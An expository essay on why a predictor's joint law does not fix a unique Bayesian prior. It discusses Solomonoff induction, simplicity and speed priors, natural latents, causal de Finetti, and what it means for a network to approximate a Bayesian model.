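For any computable predictor, we can compute a sequence on which it fails, by always choosing a next outcome that the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A mixture of all computable distributions learns to predict every computable sequence, so it can't be computable and isn't one of the distributions in the mixture. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes Levin's move to the wider class of lower-semicomputable semimeasures as an escape from this problem. That class contains its own universal mixtures, although their one-step predictions are not even lower-semicomputable.

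The universal predictor M is therefore one of the hypotheses in its own mixture, with some positive weight w. No data can change this weight, because by Bayes' theorem its posterior value after any sequence s is wM(s)/M(s) = w. The other hypotheses, multiplied by their weights, add up to (1 − w)M(s), so dividing their weights by 1 − w gives a mixture that also equals M. We can raise the weight of M from w to any number up to 1 and scale down the others proportionally without changing any prediction, and at 1 we have the single-hypothesis decomposition.

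For a finite list, the weights are identified only if the hypotheses are linearly independent. A list that contains averages of its own hypotheses doesn't meet this condition, so its weights are not identified even when every hypothesis is fixed.

### What a "simplicity prior" means

People often call Solomonoff's predictor a simplicity prior, because a short program is a more likely input than a long one. The corresponding choice in the semimeasure mixture is to give hypothesis number i the weight 2^(−K(i)). Here K(i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of i, the length of the shortest program that prints i. Marcus Hutter argued that such weights are optimal.

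Sterkenburg's 2015 paper shows that these weights don't distinguish one universal predictor from another. The mixture with weights 2^(−K(i)) is itself a hypothesis on the list, so it has some positive weight in any universal mixture. If we take that weight away and share it out among the components of the hypothesis, the predictions stay the same, and every hypothesis now has at least a constant times 2^(−K(i)). Sterkenburg also shows that the same predictor has another set of weights over the same list, in which all but two hypotheses get no more than about 2⁻ⁱ. The number 10¹⁰⁰ has a very short description, so hypothesis number 10¹⁰⁰ has a reasonable weight in the first version. In the second it has practically none, unless it happens to be one of the two exceptions. (One of these exceptions is a large mixture that makes up the difference.)

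The preference for short programs depends on the fair coin that supplies the input. Sterkenburg proves that we get the same class of predictors if the input bits come from any computable distribution that gives each individual infinite sequence probability zero, provided we adjust the machine. The bits could come from Laplace's rule, for example, or from a coin that lands 1 nine times out of ten. With that coin, an input of ten ones has probability 0.35 and an input of a single zero only 0.1, so a shorter input is no longer always more probable.

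Any predictor can be described as giving more weight to short codes, so it is a weak defense to say that every predictor in the class still has a version with fair bits, in which short programs get more weight. Under Laplace's rule, for example, we can give each sequence s a codeword of about log₂(1/P(s)) bits. A run of 100 ones then takes about 7 bits, and a particular sequence with 50 ones and 50 zeros takes about 103. Laplace's rule gives more probability to sequences with short codewords because we chose the codeword lengths to match its probabilities.

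Some of the appeal to simplicity survives in the predictions. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states that M(s) is at least 2^(−K(ρ)) × ρ(s) for every semimeasure ρ on the list. If a forecaster's loss is the sum of log₂(1/p) over the probabilities p it gave to the actual outcomes, M's loss exceeds ρ's by at most K(ρ) bits on any data. This bound concerns only the joint law, so it holds in every decomposition. It guarantees that M soon predicts almost as well as any hypothesis with a short description, but it doesn't imply that the hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(−K(ρ)). Sterkenburg thinks simplicity adds little even to the predictions, since any mixture that gives every hypothesis positive weight has a guarantee of the same form, with different constants.

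Sterkenburg (2016) argues instead, in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, that the real assumption behind these predictors is effectiveness: the data come from a source whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below. This assumption determines which hypotheses are included, but it can't make the decomposition unique, as the restriction to i.i.d. hypotheses does in de Finetti's theorem. Sterkenburg (2018) notes in *Universal Prediction* that there seems to be no smaller class of hypotheses from which we can build each universal predictor in exactly one way.

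### Description length as a tie-breaker

Simplicity could still help in another way. Suppose we know a joint law and prefer the decomposition with the shortest description.

Let D be a program that specifies some hypotheses and their prior in enough detail for another program to average them. If we put a fixed instruction in front of D, "compute the weighted average of the following model", we have a program for the joint law. The shortest description of the joint law is therefore at most a constant longer than the shortest description of any decomposition of it. We can also turn a description of the joint law into a single-hypothesis decomposition by adding a fixed instruction that gives the joint law weight 1. So the shortest description of the single-hypothesis decomposition is at most a constant longer than that of any other decomposition, and the constant is the same for every joint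 law.

All three ways of producing Laplace's rule have short descriptions. The single hypothesis is "add one to the number of ones and divide by the number of tosses plus two", the bias model is "average all coins uniformly", and the sequence model is "take every sequence, weighted by Laplace's rule". Which description is shortest depends on the programming language.

Description length does exclude some decompositions. If we split Laplace's rule according to whether the first million tosses match one particular random-looking sequence, we have to spell out that sequence, which takes about a million bits. The criterion therefore penalizes arbitrary detail, but it gives no reason to introduce hypotheses in the first place. One might hope to find the right mixture inside the shortest program for the joint law, but a program for Laplace's rule can simply count and divide, without any reference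 to coins. (The argument covers only the length of descriptions. Other measures of simplicity, such as the smallest number of dimensions that a model of the process needs, require separate treatment.)

### Charging for computing time

A natural fix is to count a program's running time as well as its length. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation (2007)* cites a measure of this kind, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" of 2002.

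If we penalize the time it takes to compute the predictions, the earlier argument still applies. Any procedure that averages a mixture also computes the joint law, so the single hypothesis takes no longer to compute than the mixture, apart from a small overhead. It may take much less time, since counting ones is faster than averaging over coins.

The mixture can win only if we count the computation for each hypothesis separately and ignore the computation needed to average them. Suppose a generator turns a secret 100-bit key into a long, random-looking stream of bits. If we know the key, we can predict the stream almost immediately. Without it, the obvious way to calculate the exact predictions is to run the generator on all 2¹⁰⁰ keys, and nobody knows a practical shortcut for a cryptographically secure generator. Each key is therefore a much faster hypothesis than the average over all the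 keys. This favours the separate keys only if we leave out the work of averaging, which a predictor that really gives these predictions has already done.

Limiting computation time also leaves the choice of universal machine open. Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor counts as a time-limited approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, because we can design a universal machine that has time to imitate only that computable predictor before the limit.

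### Fixing the language

We could instead fix the language in which people must state hypotheses. If the language can express only coins with a fixed bias, it can't express Laplace's rule as a single hypothesis, and by de Finetti's theorem the predictions then determine the prior. This result depends only on restricting the hypotheses, so we don't need to measure their lengths. If the language can also express averages of its own hypotheses, as any general programming language can, it can again express Laplace's rule as a single hypothesis.

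The constants in a general language might still decide between the coin model and the counting rule if there were a good reason to choose one language over another. We can build one universal machine on which the coin model has a one-bit code and another on which the counting rule does. Translating programs between two given machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, but we can choose machines that make this number as large as we like. According to Sterkenburg's thesis, Solomonoff looked for an objective machine for some time and later accepted the choice as subjective prior information. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to remove the dependence on the choice of machine by letting universal machines imitate each other at random and looking for the long-run distribution over machines. No such distribution exists, and he concluded that no similar approach can remove the dependence completely.

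### Scoring each hypothesis separately

The last repair limits the description length of each hypothesis but not of the prior, so it can exclude the single hypothesis. Take two coins with biases 1/3 and 2/3, and give the second a weight w whose binary expansion starts with a million random-looking digits. Their mixture takes about a million bits to describe, but each coin takes only a few. A limit of 1,000 bits per hypothesis therefore allows the two coins and rules out their mixture. The two-coin version still needs about a million bits to specify w in its prior, but the repair does not count them.

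Even so, the limit doesn't single out the coins. If w is greater than 1/2, we can replace the first coin with an equal mixture of the two. The mixture gets weight 2(1 − w), the second coin's weight falls to 2w − 1, and the joint law stays the same. The mixture takes only a few more bits to describe than the first coin, so the choice between them again depends on the language. The limit doesn't help with Laplace's rule, because the single hypothesis is short, whereas most biases between 0 and 1 have no finite description.

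Scoring each hypothesis against data gives a different result, because a particular coin can then score better than the mixture. A sequence of 100 tosses with 50 ones takes 100 bits to encode under the fair coin and 103 under Laplace's rule, so the fair coin wins if describing it takes fewer than 3 extra bits. This comparison shows which hypothesis describes those tosses more briefly, but not which decomposition of Laplace's rule to prefer. Sterkenburg notes that in minimum description length, a statistical method that Solomonoff's theory partly inspired, the measure of complexity applies to whole families of hypotheses rather than to single ones, and the statistician has to choose those families first.

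## Latent variables that any equivalent model must contain

We can ask what the decompositions of a joint law have in common instead of ranking them. If every reasonable decomposition contains some quantity, we can attribute that quantity to the predictor without choosing a decomposition. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for such quantities in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

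A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a model that explains dependence between the observed outcomes. It gives a decomposition of the predictive distribution, in which each value of the variable corresponds to a hypothesis and the variable's distribution is the prior. In Laplace's model the latent variable is the bias θ, and in the low/high model it has only two values. If Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's, anyone who knows which of Bob's hypotheses is true also knows which of Alice's is true.

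### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell divide the data into two or more observables, such as two batches of tosses, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob must agree on the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂, but they can disagree about everything else.

A latent M mediates between the observables if they are independent given M:

P(x₁, x₂ | m) = P(x₁ | m) × P(x₂ | m)

A coin's bias mediates between any two batches of its tosses, meaning that the batches are independent given the bias. The two-valued latent in the low/high model does not mediate between them, because even given "high", many ones in the first batch make ones more likely in the second.

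A variable R is redundant if each observable alone determines it. There must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that, with probability 1,

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

If someone cuts a photograph of a bicycle into small patches, the bicycle's colour is redundant as long as every patch shows it.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it mediates and is redundant. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Two well-separated regions give almost exactly the same temperature, and once we know it, knowing the molecules in one region adds almost nothing to our predictions of those in the other. Mediation excludes latents that are too coarse, and redundancy excludes those that are too fine. Sufficiency for prediction and learnability play much the same respective roles for endless sequences.

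### A mediator determines everything redundant

The main theorem is that any mediator M determines any redundant variable R. Since R can be calculated from the data alone, it has the same meaning in every model of the data, including one that contains M.

Fix a value m of M. The two observables are independent given m, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal. Let p be the probability, given m, that R has some particular value r. By independence, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal r with probability p². Because they are always equal, this probability is also p. So p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1. R can therefore have only one value for each m, so M determines it. (If R is continuous, the same argument works for ranges of values.)

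Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Because it is redundant and Bob's latent mediates, hers is a function of his. Her latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains all of its information. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, so the two differ only in their labels.

Laplace's rule gives an exact example if the batches are infinite. Let X₁ be all the odd-numbered tosses and X₂ all the even-numbered ones. The long-run share of ones is the same in both and equals the bias, so the bias is redundant. The bias also mediates between X₁ and X₂. Every decomposition of Laplace's rule in which the odd and even tosses are independent given the hypothesis must therefore determine the bias, as the sequence model does. Unlike de Finetti's theorem, this result doesn't require i.i.d. hypotheses, but it excludes the single hypothesis and the low/high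 model because they don't mediate.

The theorem covers only what can be determined from the data. The lamp whose state depends on which of two identical copies is true isn't redundant, so Bob's model needn't contain it. A reader replying to the online version of *Natural Latents* points out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine, even approximately.

### Only natural latents carry the guarantee

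Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ and is a function of any mediator Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₁ is constant once we condition on it and so is independent of X₂. He would then have one hypothesis for each possible first batch, with the predictor's probability for that batch as its prior weight. X₁ must therefore determine Alice's latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. This makes her latent redundant, and because it also mediates, it is natural.

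Readers of the online version noted that it is essential to assume Alice's latent mediates. A constant, for example, is a function of every latent Bob could have but explains nothing.

The proof relies on rival models that few people would propose, in which Bob treats one entire batch of tosses as the hidden cause of the other. If we had grounds to exclude such models, the guarantee could cover more of Alice's latents. Wentworth and Lorell accept this, and claim only that their conditions are the most general without further constraints on Bob.

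### Two batches of 1,000 tosses

With finite batches, the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell describe a third agent, Carol, who has a uniform prior over a coin's bias and so predicts by Laplace's rule. She tosses the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which is 1 if most tosses landed 1 and 0 if most landed 0. She then does the same with another 1,000 tosses.

The two medians differ a little less than 2% of the time, mostly when the bias is close to 1/2, so the median is approximately redundant. Wentworth and Lorell measure the redundancy error by the average entropy that remains in the first median once we know the second batch, which they calculate as 0.058 bits.

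The bias mediates exactly, because the tosses are independent given the bias. The theorem should therefore still hold approximately, so that the bias nearly determines the median. In general, the entropy that a redundant variable still has once we know the mediator is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave a tighter bound as an exercise, and it takes one line. If M is the bias and R the median of the first batch, then

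H(R | M) = H(R | M, X₂) ≤ H(R | X₂) = 0.058 bits

The first step holds because R depends only on the first batch, so once we know the bias, the second batch adds no information about R. The second step holds because knowing less can't reduce the average entropy. A direct calculation gives about 0.041 bits.

The median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. The bias does mediate, but no finite batch of tosses determines it exactly. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of ones typically differs from the bias by about 0.016. By Wentworth and Lorell's measure, the redundancy error of the exact bias is infinite, because infinitely many decimal places remain unknown. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* therefore treats the bias as natural only "to reasonable precision".

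*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a follow-up from July 2026, uses a measure that stays finite. It defines the redundancy error as the information about the latent that the other batch would still add. For the bias this is half a bit, and longer batches don't reduce it, because a second batch of the same length doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds ½ log₂ 2 bits.

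The table applies this measure to Carol's batches. The mediation error is the information the batches still give about each other once we know the latent. The redundancy error is the total for the two batches.

| Latent variable | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 |
| Median of the first batch | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Share of ones in the first batch, rounded to steps of about five standard errors | 0.5 | 0.7 |
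| Exact bias | 0 | 1.0 |
| Number of ones in the first batch | 0 | 6.1 |

No row is close to zero in both columns. For normally distributed observables, the follow-up derives the optimal trade-off between the two errors. When the observables are almost perfectly correlated, every latent has an error of at least about a fifth of a bit, either in mediation or in redundancy for one of the observables. The bias is still a good summary of long batches, because the information the batches share grows by about half a bit each time their length doubles, while the bias's redundancy error stays the same. But longer batches alone can't make both errors vanish.

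### When there is no natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some function f₁(X₁) always equals some function f₂(X₂), and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. Few joint distributions satisfy both conditions. Under Laplace's rule, any first finite batch can occur with any second. If f₁ gave different values for two first batches, f₂ would have to equal both values for the same second batch, so f₁ and f₂ must be constant. The batches remain dependent after conditioning on a constant, so they have no exact natural latent.

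*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (June 2026) shows that a small amount of noise can destroy a natural latent. If X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it, the bit is a natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two observables still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative latent is exactly redundant.

The post relates the two conditions to older work in information theory. In 1973, Gács and Körner asked how much information two people could each extract from their own observable while being certain to agree. In 1975, Wyner asked for the least information a mediator can carry about the observables. The observables' mutual information is always at least the first quantity and at most the second. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

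Under Laplace's rule, the first two tosses have no extractable common information and 0.08 bits of mutual information, while their simplest mediator carries 0.43 bits. Wyner's solution for pairs of bits like these is an equal mixture of two coins with biases 0.2113 and 0.7887. The same mixture also matches Laplace's rule for three tosses. Each of the two tosses is also a mediator by itself. None of these three mediators determines another, so Alice and Bob can assign the same probabilities to the two tosses but explain them with latents that cannot be translated exactly into each other.

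### The choice of observables

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data. Take four bits, where the second copies the first, the fourth copies the third, and the first and third are independent fair bits. If X₁ is the first and third bits and X₂ is the second and fourth, the natural latent consists of both independent bits. If X₁ is the first two bits and X₂ the last two, the observables are independent, so the natural latent is a constant. If X₁ is the first bit and X₂ the other three, it is the first bit. The joint law is the same each time, so the predictions determine a natural latent only relative to a division of the data. (If X₁ is the past of a process and X₂ its future, the mediators include the hidden states in models of that process.)

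Wentworth and Lorell's error bound gets worse as the number of observables increases, so they advise treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two observables of 500 rolls each. Each batch gives a good estimate of the die's bias, whereas a single roll reveals little about it.

### Agents who only nearly agree

A trained network and a person will never assign the same probability to everything, so the assumption of identical predictions is a serious limitation. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gave a counterexample in 2024. Two observables, X₁ and X₂, each consist of a million bits. Under the first distribution, X₂ is a copy of X₁, and the natural latent is the million-bit string. Under the second, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and the natural latent is a constant. Alice puts all but 2⁻⁵⁰ of her weight on the first distribution, and Bob puts all but 2⁻⁵⁰ of his on the second.

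Alice's latent is the string and Bob's is a constant. For each agent, the mediation and redundancy errors are only about a billionth of a bit, and the relative entropy between the two joint distributions is about 50 bits. Yet the latents differ by a million bits, and Alice can't recover hers from Bob's.

One could object that Alice and Bob are far from agreeing, since one is almost certain that X₂ matches X₁ and the other is almost certain that it doesn't. The post suggests that relative entropy may be the wrong measure of closeness. In the replies, one reader argues that a small amount of evidence can reasonably change which concepts are useful, as when one experiment decides between two theories of the brain. The replies also include a proposal that a realistic agent would keep the two laws as separate hypotheses, each with its own latent. People may well think this way, but it brings back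 the choice of hypotheses that natural latents were meant to avoid.

The post offers a partial repair by constructing a particular latent for which the disagreement can be bounded, although the bound weakens as the number of variables grows. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, a reply on behalf of the project says that a version based on Solomonoff's theory is robust to approximate agreement. The same discussion includes a warning that anyone who tries to apply the results directly to language models is probably deeply confused.

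### A failed proof and its replacement

The finite redundancy measure in the table is a weaker requirement than Wentworth and Lorell's entropy measure. They call latents that meet the weaker requirement "stochastic" and those that meet the stricter one "deterministic". They conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one of similar quality also exists, and in August 2025 they published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy reported finding a fatal flaw in the proof after working through it for about 20 hours.

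A year later, Lorell (2026) announced a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He had spent about a month developing it with language models, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepted it. A reader who had independently formalized the conjecture found that the proof settled their version too.

Lorell's theorem is that some function of the observables always has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic latent. Readers soon reduced this factor to 96 and showed that it can't be below about 1.95. The theorem is important because it covers every joint distribution with finitely many outcomes, but even a factor of 96 is too large to be useful for the coin. The exact bias has a total error of 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees only a function with a total error of at most 96 bits, and a constant has a total error of just 3.9 bits. The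 rounded share of ones in the table has a total error of about 1.2 bits.

### Data from several environments

Richer data can also make more of a model identifiable. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) examines whether X causes Y or Y causes X, using pairs of observations from several environments, such as patients' symptoms X and diagnoses Y from several hospitals. Independent draws from one fixed distribution aren't enough to determine the causal direction without further assumptions, because we can always write the distribution either as P(X) × P(Y | X) or as P(Y) × P(X | Y).

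Suppose the pairs within an environment are exchangeable and that, given the X values of some pairs, their Y values are independent of the X value of any other pair. Guo and colleagues prove that the joint distribution is then a mixture over two independent latent variables, one that controls the distribution of X and one that controls how Y depends on X.

For example, suppose that in each environment the chance that X is 1 is either 1/4 or 3/4, and the chance that Y differs from X is either 0.1 or 0.3, with all four combinations equally likely. If we see only one pair from each environment, X and Y are interchangeable, since each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and they differ 20% of the time.

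Two pairs from each environment break the symmetry. If the first X is 1, the first Y is 1 with probability 0.8, whatever the second X is. But if the first Y is 1, the first X is 1 with probability 0.84 when the second Y is 1 and 0.75 when it is 0. The second Y is evidence about the chance that Y is 1 in this environment, and that chance is linked to how X depends on Y. So only one of the two ways of writing the distribution has independent parts.

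If the pairs must be i.i.d. given the hypothesis, then by de Finetti's theorem the joint law determines the prior over distributions of a pair. Guo and colleagues' condition tests whether that prior splits into independent parts for X and for Y given X. To conclude that X causes Y, we also have to assume that causal mechanisms vary independently of each other between environments. Even under that assumption, the method can't distinguish among models in which a hidden common cause affects both X and Y.

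## What it can mean to approximate a Bayesian model

Researchers often claim that a trained network approximates a Bayesian model. Without a restriction on the hypotheses, this claim is true of every predictor. Any predictor defines a joint distribution, which is a mixture with only one hypothesis, the distribution itself. Every predictor therefore matches some Bayesian model exactly.

Suppose a predictor commits the gambler's fallacy. After k ones in n tosses, it gives another 1 a probability of (n − k + 1)/(n + 2), so each 1 makes the next one less likely. These predictions are exactly Bayesian if the only hypothesis is the joint distribution they define, which amounts to being certain from the start that the tosses tend to even out. But if each hypothesis must be a coin with a fixed bias θ, no prior gives these predictions. The predictor gives two ones in the first two tosses a probability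 of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Under a mixture of coins, that probability is the average of θ², which is at least the square of the average θ. The average θ must be 1/2 to match the first prediction, so the probability of two ones would have to be at least 1/4.

### The triviality objection

Psychologists have argued about the same problem, because many of them model perception and judgement as Bayesian inference. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, object that modellers can adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities until the model fits, which makes it unfalsifiable. Speekenbrink and Shanks (2011), in *Is everyone Bayes?*, sketch a proof that all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality unless something constrains these. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that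 the Bayesian approach is a framework, like the germ theory of disease, and that only specific models can be falsified. They think the content of a Bayesian model lies in its claims about the problem that people are solving. This seems right, and it implies that "Bayesian" has no testable content until someone states the hypotheses.

*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) proves that when there are finitely many possible states of the world, the only change in beliefs that Bayes' rule excludes is giving weight to a state that was previously ruled out. For example, suppose everyone in a large group gives a claim probability 1/2, then receives some private news, and afterwards gives the claim probability 0.9. They could all be Bayesian, even though a Bayesian expects the posterior to equal the prior on average. They may all have thought there was a 4/9 chance of news that would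 refute the claim, and none of them received it. Their expected posterior was then 5/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0 = 1/2, which equals their prior. Stricter tests in the earlier literature assumed more, for example that people know how often each kind of news arrives.

Successive forecasts can be Bayesian even when they contradict each other. A predictor as defined here gives only one-step predictions, which always fit together into a joint law. A forecaster who announces a distribution for the whole remaining future at every step could violate Bayes' rule by changing the forecast in a way that the latest outcome doesn't justify. But *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024) shows that, for any finite run of outcomes and any succession of forecasts that give every possible future positive probability, there is a larger probability space in which each forecast results from conditioning on everything learned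 so far. This can include more than the outcomes, just as a weather forecaster learns much more each day than whether it rained.

Restricting the hypotheses makes the claim testable, but more than one model can still fit the same predictions. A network that predicts by Laplace's rule fits the bias model and the low/high model equally well. Someone who says that it approximates the bias model in particular could mean one of four things.

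### A way of writing the predictions

On the most modest reading, the Bayesian model is a convenient way of writing the joint law. In this view, which Vovk reports is sometimes called predictivism, a Bayesian should start with a single distribution over the observations and then write it as a mixture if that makes the mathematics easier. He quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who advised his colleagues to concentrate on the Roman letters (observables) and not on the Greek ones (parameters). Fortini and Petrone similarly treat the predictive distribution as a rule for learning from data.

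The argument for predictivism is that we can settle a bet on the tosses but often can't settle one on a parameter. On the predictivist reading, "the network approximates the bias model" and "the network approximates the low/high model" are the same claim in different notation.

The main objection is that people use hypotheses to draw conclusions that the predictions don't determine, such as cautious estimates of harm or guesses about the lamp in the next room. A predictivist can reply that if we care about the lamp, we should include it among the observables and ask for a joint distribution that covers it. This position is consistent, but it requires giving up methods that select a single hypothesis or justifying them some other way. It also doesn't explain how a system comes to make its predictions.

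In cognitive science, instrumentalists take a similar view of minds. According to Rescorla (2025), in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, they treat a Bayesian model as a useful summary of how inputs map to outputs, without claiming that the head contains priors. They can point out that any mapping can be computed in infinitely many ways. Griffiths and colleagues compare their models to the theory of aerodynamics, which helps explain how birds fly without describing muscles and bones.

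In *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?*, Zednik and Jäkel (2014) object that instrumentalism gives researchers no reason to expect anything in the brain to match the model. They prefer to use Bayesian models as a source of ideas. For example, once psychologists had described categorization as Bayesian inference, they could borrow approximate algorithms from artificial intelligence and test them against human data. None of the three algorithms they tried explicitly represents all the hypotheses and their prior.

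### The source of the training data

The Bayesian model could instead be the process that generated the training data. Suppose a programmer generates each training sequence by drawing a bias uniformly between 0 and 1 and then repeatedly tossing a coin with that bias. The hypotheses are the possible biases, and the prior is the uniform distribution over them. A network trained on these sequences approximates the bias model if its predictions are close to the best possible predictions for sequences generated this way.

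Some theories of language models take this form. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) discusses one by Xie and colleagues. In that theory, each training document has a hidden concept drawn at random, and the text comes from a hidden Markov model for that concept, which is a Markov chain whose hidden states produce the visible words. Learning from examples in a prompt is then treated as inference about the concept. Psychologists do something similar when they measure how often various quantities occur in the world and use those frequencies as people's priors.

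This reading has the advantage that we can check it by looking at the programmer's code, but what we find there may have left no trace in the network. Another programmer could simulate an urn that George Pólya studied, which starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 0. The program draws a ball at random, records it, and puts it back with another ball of the same kind. After k ones in n draws, the urn holds k + 1 balls marked 1 among n + 2, so the draws follow Laplace's rule, although the program never picks a bias. Each possible training file has the same probability under both programs. If they produce the same file, and the training procedure is the same, the two networks will have identical weights, but on the origin reading only one of them approximates a mixture of coins.

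A defender can reply that the origin still explains the predictions, and that we can use it to work out what would happen if someone changed the source. If the first programmer starts to draw mostly high biases, a retrained network will assign a higher probability to ones. This is useful knowledge, but it is about the training process. Also, nobody wrote a generating program for ordinary text, so we have to choose a description of the source before we can derive a prior from it.

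### A convention

We could also stipulate a condition that singles out one decomposition, and use "the Bayesian model behind the network" to mean that decomposition. For example, if the condition is that all hypotheses are i.i.d., a network that follows Laplace's rule for sequences of any length has a uniform implicit prior. This claim is precise, and it depends only on the network's predictions.

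The prior depends partly on the condition we choose, but it can still be informative, just as longitude is useful to sailors even though it depends on a convention. We can compare two networks measured under the same condition, and a surprising prior can direct attention to surprising predictions. These uses are justified as long as people state the condition and don't treat the result as a discovery about what the network believes.

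Research on human perception shows how much the convention can matter. In a standard model, a person estimates a quantity by combining a noisy impression of it with a prior. If the prior has standard deviation σ₀ and the noise has standard deviation σ, both with normal distributions, the best estimate gives the impression a weight of

σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²)

which depends only on the ratio σ₀/σ. A person with σ₀ = 2 and σ = 1 gives the impression a weight of 4/5, and so does a person with σ₀ = 4 and σ = 2. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) reports that the absolute sizes of the two have little influence on behaviour, so researchers who try to infer both from a person's responses recover little more than the ratio. They can get an answer by fixing one of the two in advance. But if they set the noise to half its true size, the prior will also come out half as wide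 as it should be.

*PriorProbe* (2026) describes a common version of this convention, in which researchers assume that everyone has the same likelihood and attribute differences between people to their priors. Another method uses each answer to generate the next stimulus, so that over a long chain the answers come to follow the person's prior. The experimenter must supply the likelihood here too, and the wrong one can bias the result.

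Trained networks also rarely meet such conditions exactly. If a network's predictions depend slightly on the order of the tosses, no prior over coins reproduces them. To approximate the network with a Bayesian model, one must then define "nearest" and choose the nearest mixture.

### The mechanism inside the system

The most ambitious reading is that the Bayesian model describes what happens inside the system. Rescorla defends this view of the mind, which he calls realism. He argues that if a Bayesian model explains perception well, we have reason to think that priors and posteriors are real mental states that cause people's estimates.

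The usual argument for realism is that a model's success would otherwise be a miracle. Zednik and Jäkel quote neuroscientists who used this argument to conclude from near-optimal behaviour that neurons represent probability distributions. But other mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and Zednik and Jäkel cite a demonstration that even a suitably prepared lookup table can match a Bayesian observer.

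The philosopher Ned Block, whom Rescorla answers at length, gives an example from botany. Researchers divided each pea plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, constant in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high and more in the variable pot when it was low. A sensible gambler would behave the same way, but a pea plant has no nervous system in which to represent probabilities. Block suspects that evolution may have given our perceptual systems similar shortcuts.

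Rescorla agrees that the plants have no such representations. He notes that anything can be described in Bayesian terms. We could even say that a lectern stays where it is because it is confident that it is already in the best place in the universe. That description explains nothing, whereas the best Bayesian models of perception make quantitative predictions about many different illusions, and Rescorla sees no non-Bayesian rival that does as well. *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* (Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann, 2018) disagrees, arguing that the Bayesian approach is no simpler, more unifying or more rational than the alternatives, so its success doesn't justify realism.

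Non-identifiability adds a problem that this debate mostly leaves aside. Even if predictive success shows that a system implements some Bayesian model, it equally supports every decomposition of the same joint law into a prior and hypotheses. If a system follows Laplace's rule, for example, we can't tell from its predictions whether it has a prior over biases or over "low" and "high".

To decide that, we have to look inside. Consider three programs:

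- A counter stores k and n and calculates (k + 1)/(n + 2).
- A grid program stores weights for a thousand evenly spaced biases. It multiplies each weight by θ after a 1 and by 1 − θ after a 0, and then averages. Its predictions match Laplace's rule almost exactly.
- A table lists the prediction for every history up to some length.

The grid program clearly carries out the updates of the bias model and the table clearly doesn't, but the counter is harder to classify. Rescorla allows a system to encode a whole distribution in a few parameters instead of listing its probabilities one by one. The numbers k and n encode the posterior over biases in this way, since it is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. However, they also determine the posterior weights of "low" and "high". An internal state from which we can calculate a posterior is therefore weak evidence for any particular set of hypotheses.

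A better test is to change the prior and see what else has to change. Suppose the new prior gives half the weight to a coin that always lands 1 and spreads the other half uniformly. The grid program needs only that coin on its list and new starting weights. The counter needs a new formula, and the table needs almost all of its entries replaced.

Rescorla makes an argument of this kind about people. In one experiment, participants in a virtual environment judged distances travelled, and their judgements shifted towards the session's average distance, although they received almost no feedback. Rescorla's explanation is that their prior had adapted to the distances they met. Block replies that a mechanism that simulates the effect of a prior might also simulate the effect of a change of prior. Rescorla accepts this possibility but asks for an actual model. The argument is better than the one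 from miracles because it draws on a pattern across several joint laws instead of one. It is still not conclusive, because we could describe each new joint law in terms of "low" and "high" by changing the distribution of biases within each of those two categories.

Williams and Drayson point out that the debate tends to conflate two questions: whether a model describes the inner causes or only the inputs and outputs, and whether we should regard the model as true or merely as useful. One can be a realist about a model of inputs and outputs. For a trained network, this would mean claiming that its joint law really is close to Laplace's, without claiming anything about how it calculates the predictions.

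The four readings can give different answers for the same network. Suppose we train a network on draws from Pólya's urn, and it learns to follow Laplace's rule by counting. The source of its data contained no biases, the i.i.d. convention gives it a uniform prior over biases, and its mechanism doesn't favor either biases or the low/high hypotheses. A predictivist would see no disagreement to resolve.

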